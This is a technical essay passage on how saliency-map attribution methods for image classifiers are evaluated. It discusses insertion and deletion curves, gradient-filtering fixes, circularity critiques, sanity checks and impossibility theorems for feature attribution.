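The most striking of that evidence comes from Zhang and McMillan's test on a completely black picture. They ran the search targeting each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network did not already predict for that picture. The mask could blend black with a second flat colour, so the finished input contained a pattern made by the mask and nothing from any photograph. ResNet50 ranked the target class first 97.1% of the time, and the rate across six networks ranged from 92.8% to 100%.

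This is good evidence that the search can create support for a class where there was none. It is weaker evidence of how much of the insertion score arises that way, because the search uses partly transparent masks, whereas the insertion test switches each pixel fully on or off.

The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, filters the gradients during the search. The strict version compares each unit's activation with its value on the full photograph and blocks gradients that would move it further from that value. If a unit was at 3 on the photograph and is now at 2, only gradients that would raise it get through. The loose version only blocks gradients that would switch on units that were inactive on the photograph. With either version, the black canvas produced the requested class at most 0.4% of the time.

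The filters lowered the insertion score substantially and brought the ratio back to the normal range. The loose version still beat Grad-CAM on both insertion and deletion, with a slightly higher ratio. But a normal ratio doesn't guarantee that a map shows how the model reached its answer. A third version, which blocks only changes that push an activation further below its original value, had a normal ratio of 0.424 on VGG16 and still produced the requested class from the black canvas 95.2% of the time.

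### Is a deletion test just another attribution method?

Occlusion produces a map by deleting a feature and recording the change in the output, which is also how a deletion test scores a map. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) conclude that a deletion test uses one attribution method as the ground truth for another. On this view, a good score shows that two methods agree, not that either is faithful.

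Ju and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Leave-one-out scores a word by deleting it, Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE replaces other words with a padding symbol. They then ran the test with three kinds of modification, one to match each method. High scores are good in every column, but scores can't be compared across columns.

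| Method | Top words deleted | Top words replaced | Low-ranked words padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method does best on the test that most resembles it. RISE and Any Segment Explanation may also do well for this reason, since both compute their scores by hiding parts of the image, as the deletion test does.

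Ju and colleagues recommend no longer using such tests to compare methods, which seems too strong. Agreement with a deletion differs from agreement with another attribution method such as Grad-CAM, because a deletion actually changes the model's input, and the resulting fall in output is a fact about the model. The circularity becomes a problem when a paper reports that fall as "faithfulness" in general, as though it didn't depend on the choice of deletion.

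A check that isn't circular needs a network whose workings are known in advance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set the weights of such a network by hand. It recognises a few fixed colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs the most common one, so they knew which pixels mattered. They ranked attribution methods by how well the maps matched those pixels and compared that ranking with the ones from insertion and deletion. The rank correlation was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. They then added channels that disturb the count whenever an unfamiliar colour appears, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar images. The correlations fell to 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion.

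Part of the mismatch comes from how the comparison was set up, because the true ranking depended on the values in each map, while insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels. A hand-built colour counter is also very different from a ResNet. Still, insertion did worse than deletion in both versions.

### The case for optimising the curves

One reply to the circularity argument is that if researchers judge maps by these curves, they might as well search directly for the map with the best curve. Zhou and Shah (2022) point out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that the best method is already known for some measures. Occlusion provably gets the best possible score on any test of whether removing the single top-ranked word changes the label, so there is nothing to gain from trying other methods on such a test.

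For the full curves, they used a search that builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On a sentiment classifier, the difference between their versions of the deletion and insertion scores was 0.720 for the search's ranking, 0.649 for LIME and 0.006 for a random ranking. The results also held up on other measures, and they found no strong evidence that the search was exploiting quirks of the model.

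That looks like the opposite of what Zhang and McMillan found. The most likely explanation is that photographs allow many more ways to get a high score without showing how the model reached its answer. The sentences averaged 19 words, which allows about half a million combinations of visible and hidden words. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has about 50,000 pixels, and EQO could set each one to any level between hidden and visible.

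Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) argue in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that if people want maps with good areas under the deletion and insertion curves, the principled approach is to optimise those areas directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to read an image classifier's internal features and output a map. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, fills the rest with black, blur or noise, and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the original class, leaving the classifier unchanged.

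Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM had the largest difference between insertion and deletion scores, at 0.494 compared with 0.422 for RISE. It ranked first on three of the classifiers and fifth on VGG16. Its maps also changed least when the researchers added a little noise to the photograph. On ResNet50, blacking out pixels in Ra-NEM's order changed the label after 16.8% of them on average, compared with 24.2% for RISE. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM outscored RISE and Integrated Gradients whether the test used noise, black or blur.

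These extra results are less independent than they look, because counting the pixels needed to change the label is a deletion test scored differently. Stability under noise is desirable, but it doesn't show that a map reflects how the model reached its answer, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. Møller and colleagues did not run a channel test, so whether Ra-NEM's maps depend on rerouting is an open question.

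There is some reason to expect less of this kind of exploit with Ra-NEM than with EQO, because Ra-NEM learns one rule from 10,000 photographs and can't tailor a pattern to each new one. Schinagl and colleagues, whose AHA network also trains on the two scores, were worried about this exploit. During training, they rank grid squares instead of single pixels, keep changing the grid's size and position, and penalise isolated peaks. They also offer three optional steps of further optimisation on the photograph being explained. Those steps make AHA more like EQO, so the channel test would be most informative when they are used.

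Combining several measures into one score doesn't solve the problem either. Domeniconi and colleagues constructed naive maps that did well on ADCC, a composite score designed to penalise trivial maps.

### Randomising the weights

A more basic check is whether the map depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones and computing the map again. The tester can randomise the whole network, go through it layer by layer, or randomise only one layer. If the map hardly changes, it can't reveal much about the trained model. For example, a map that always highlights the centre of the image would fail. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that failed, and describes a companion check that trains a second network on shuffled labels.

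Whether an attribution method passes a sanity check depends on the test images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. When a method fails on ordinary photographs, it may be partly because they have one prominent object, which the maps for a trained and an untrained network can both highlight.

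Ra-NEM passed, with a rank correlation of 0.051 between the maps before and after randomisation. Møller and colleagues take this as a sign that it hasn't simply learned to outline objects. I'd be wary of that inference

Ra-NEM takes the classifier's internal features as input, so a network that had learned to outline objects from those features would also produce nonsense once they became random.

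Passing this test gives no evidence about rerouting either, because an unconstrained EQO map comes from the network's own gradients and so should change completely when the weights do.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some questions can't be answered from a map, however good its score is. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives pixel scores that add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the reference. If a model just adds up separate functions of each pixel, a linear method gives each pixel the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. Grad-CAM isn't generally complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

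A pixel can get the same score in two models that respond differently to it. Suppose an image has a single pixel with a brightness of 0.5, and the reference is black. Model A outputs 0.2 for black, rises to 0.6 at a brightness of 0.3 and stays there. Model B also starts at 0.2, rises to 0.9 at a brightness of 0.3, then falls and passes through 0.6 at 0.5. Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the change in output from the reference, which is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for both models. But making the pixel slightly brighter leaves model A's output unchanged and lowers model B's.

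The theorem extends this to many pixels. Take any rule that looks only at the attribution and decides which of two behaviours the model has near the image. Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects the second behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the chance that it correctly reports the first, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

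and tossing a coin does equally well. Two conditions apply. The reference must lie outside the range of changes in question, and the possible models must include functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

The theorem describes the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on three datasets of small images, changing one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, and so did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. Changing single pixels is a harsh test, because people look for regions in heat maps. The theorem also applies to groups of pixels, but the experiment didn't test them.

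The theorem doesn't cover tests that run the model on changed images, because they don't infer the answer from a summary. Suppose we want to know whether a 5% change in a pixel's brightness can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the brightness. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula then gives a 92% chance of detecting the effect with five random trials and no false alarms. Testing ten pixels together, such as a small watermark, takes about 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially as more pixels are added.

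A narrower question takes much less computation to answer. One run is enough to test whether a country classifier changes its answer when a particular road sign is painted the colour of the wall, but the result applies only to that sign, photograph and paint.

### Which claim each test supports

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| High insertion score | These pixels can drive the output when this replacement covers the rest |
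| Low deletion score | The output falls quickly when this replacement covers these pixels |
| Map changes when the weights are random | The map depends on what the network learned |
| Low ratio after channel removal | In the insertion test, these pixels work largely through channels that supported the original answer |

People usually want to make a stronger claim, that particular pixels drove the answer on the full photograph through a particular route in the model. The channel test comes closest to supporting this, but it still uses partial images. Activation patching would be a more direct test. It would cover the cow's head, restore a few chosen channels to their original values while the head stays covered, and check whether the probability of "cow" recovers. If it does, and restoring equally many other active channels doesn't have the same effect, the chosen channels probably carried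 the head's effect. Zhang and McMillan have not yet tried this on their maps.
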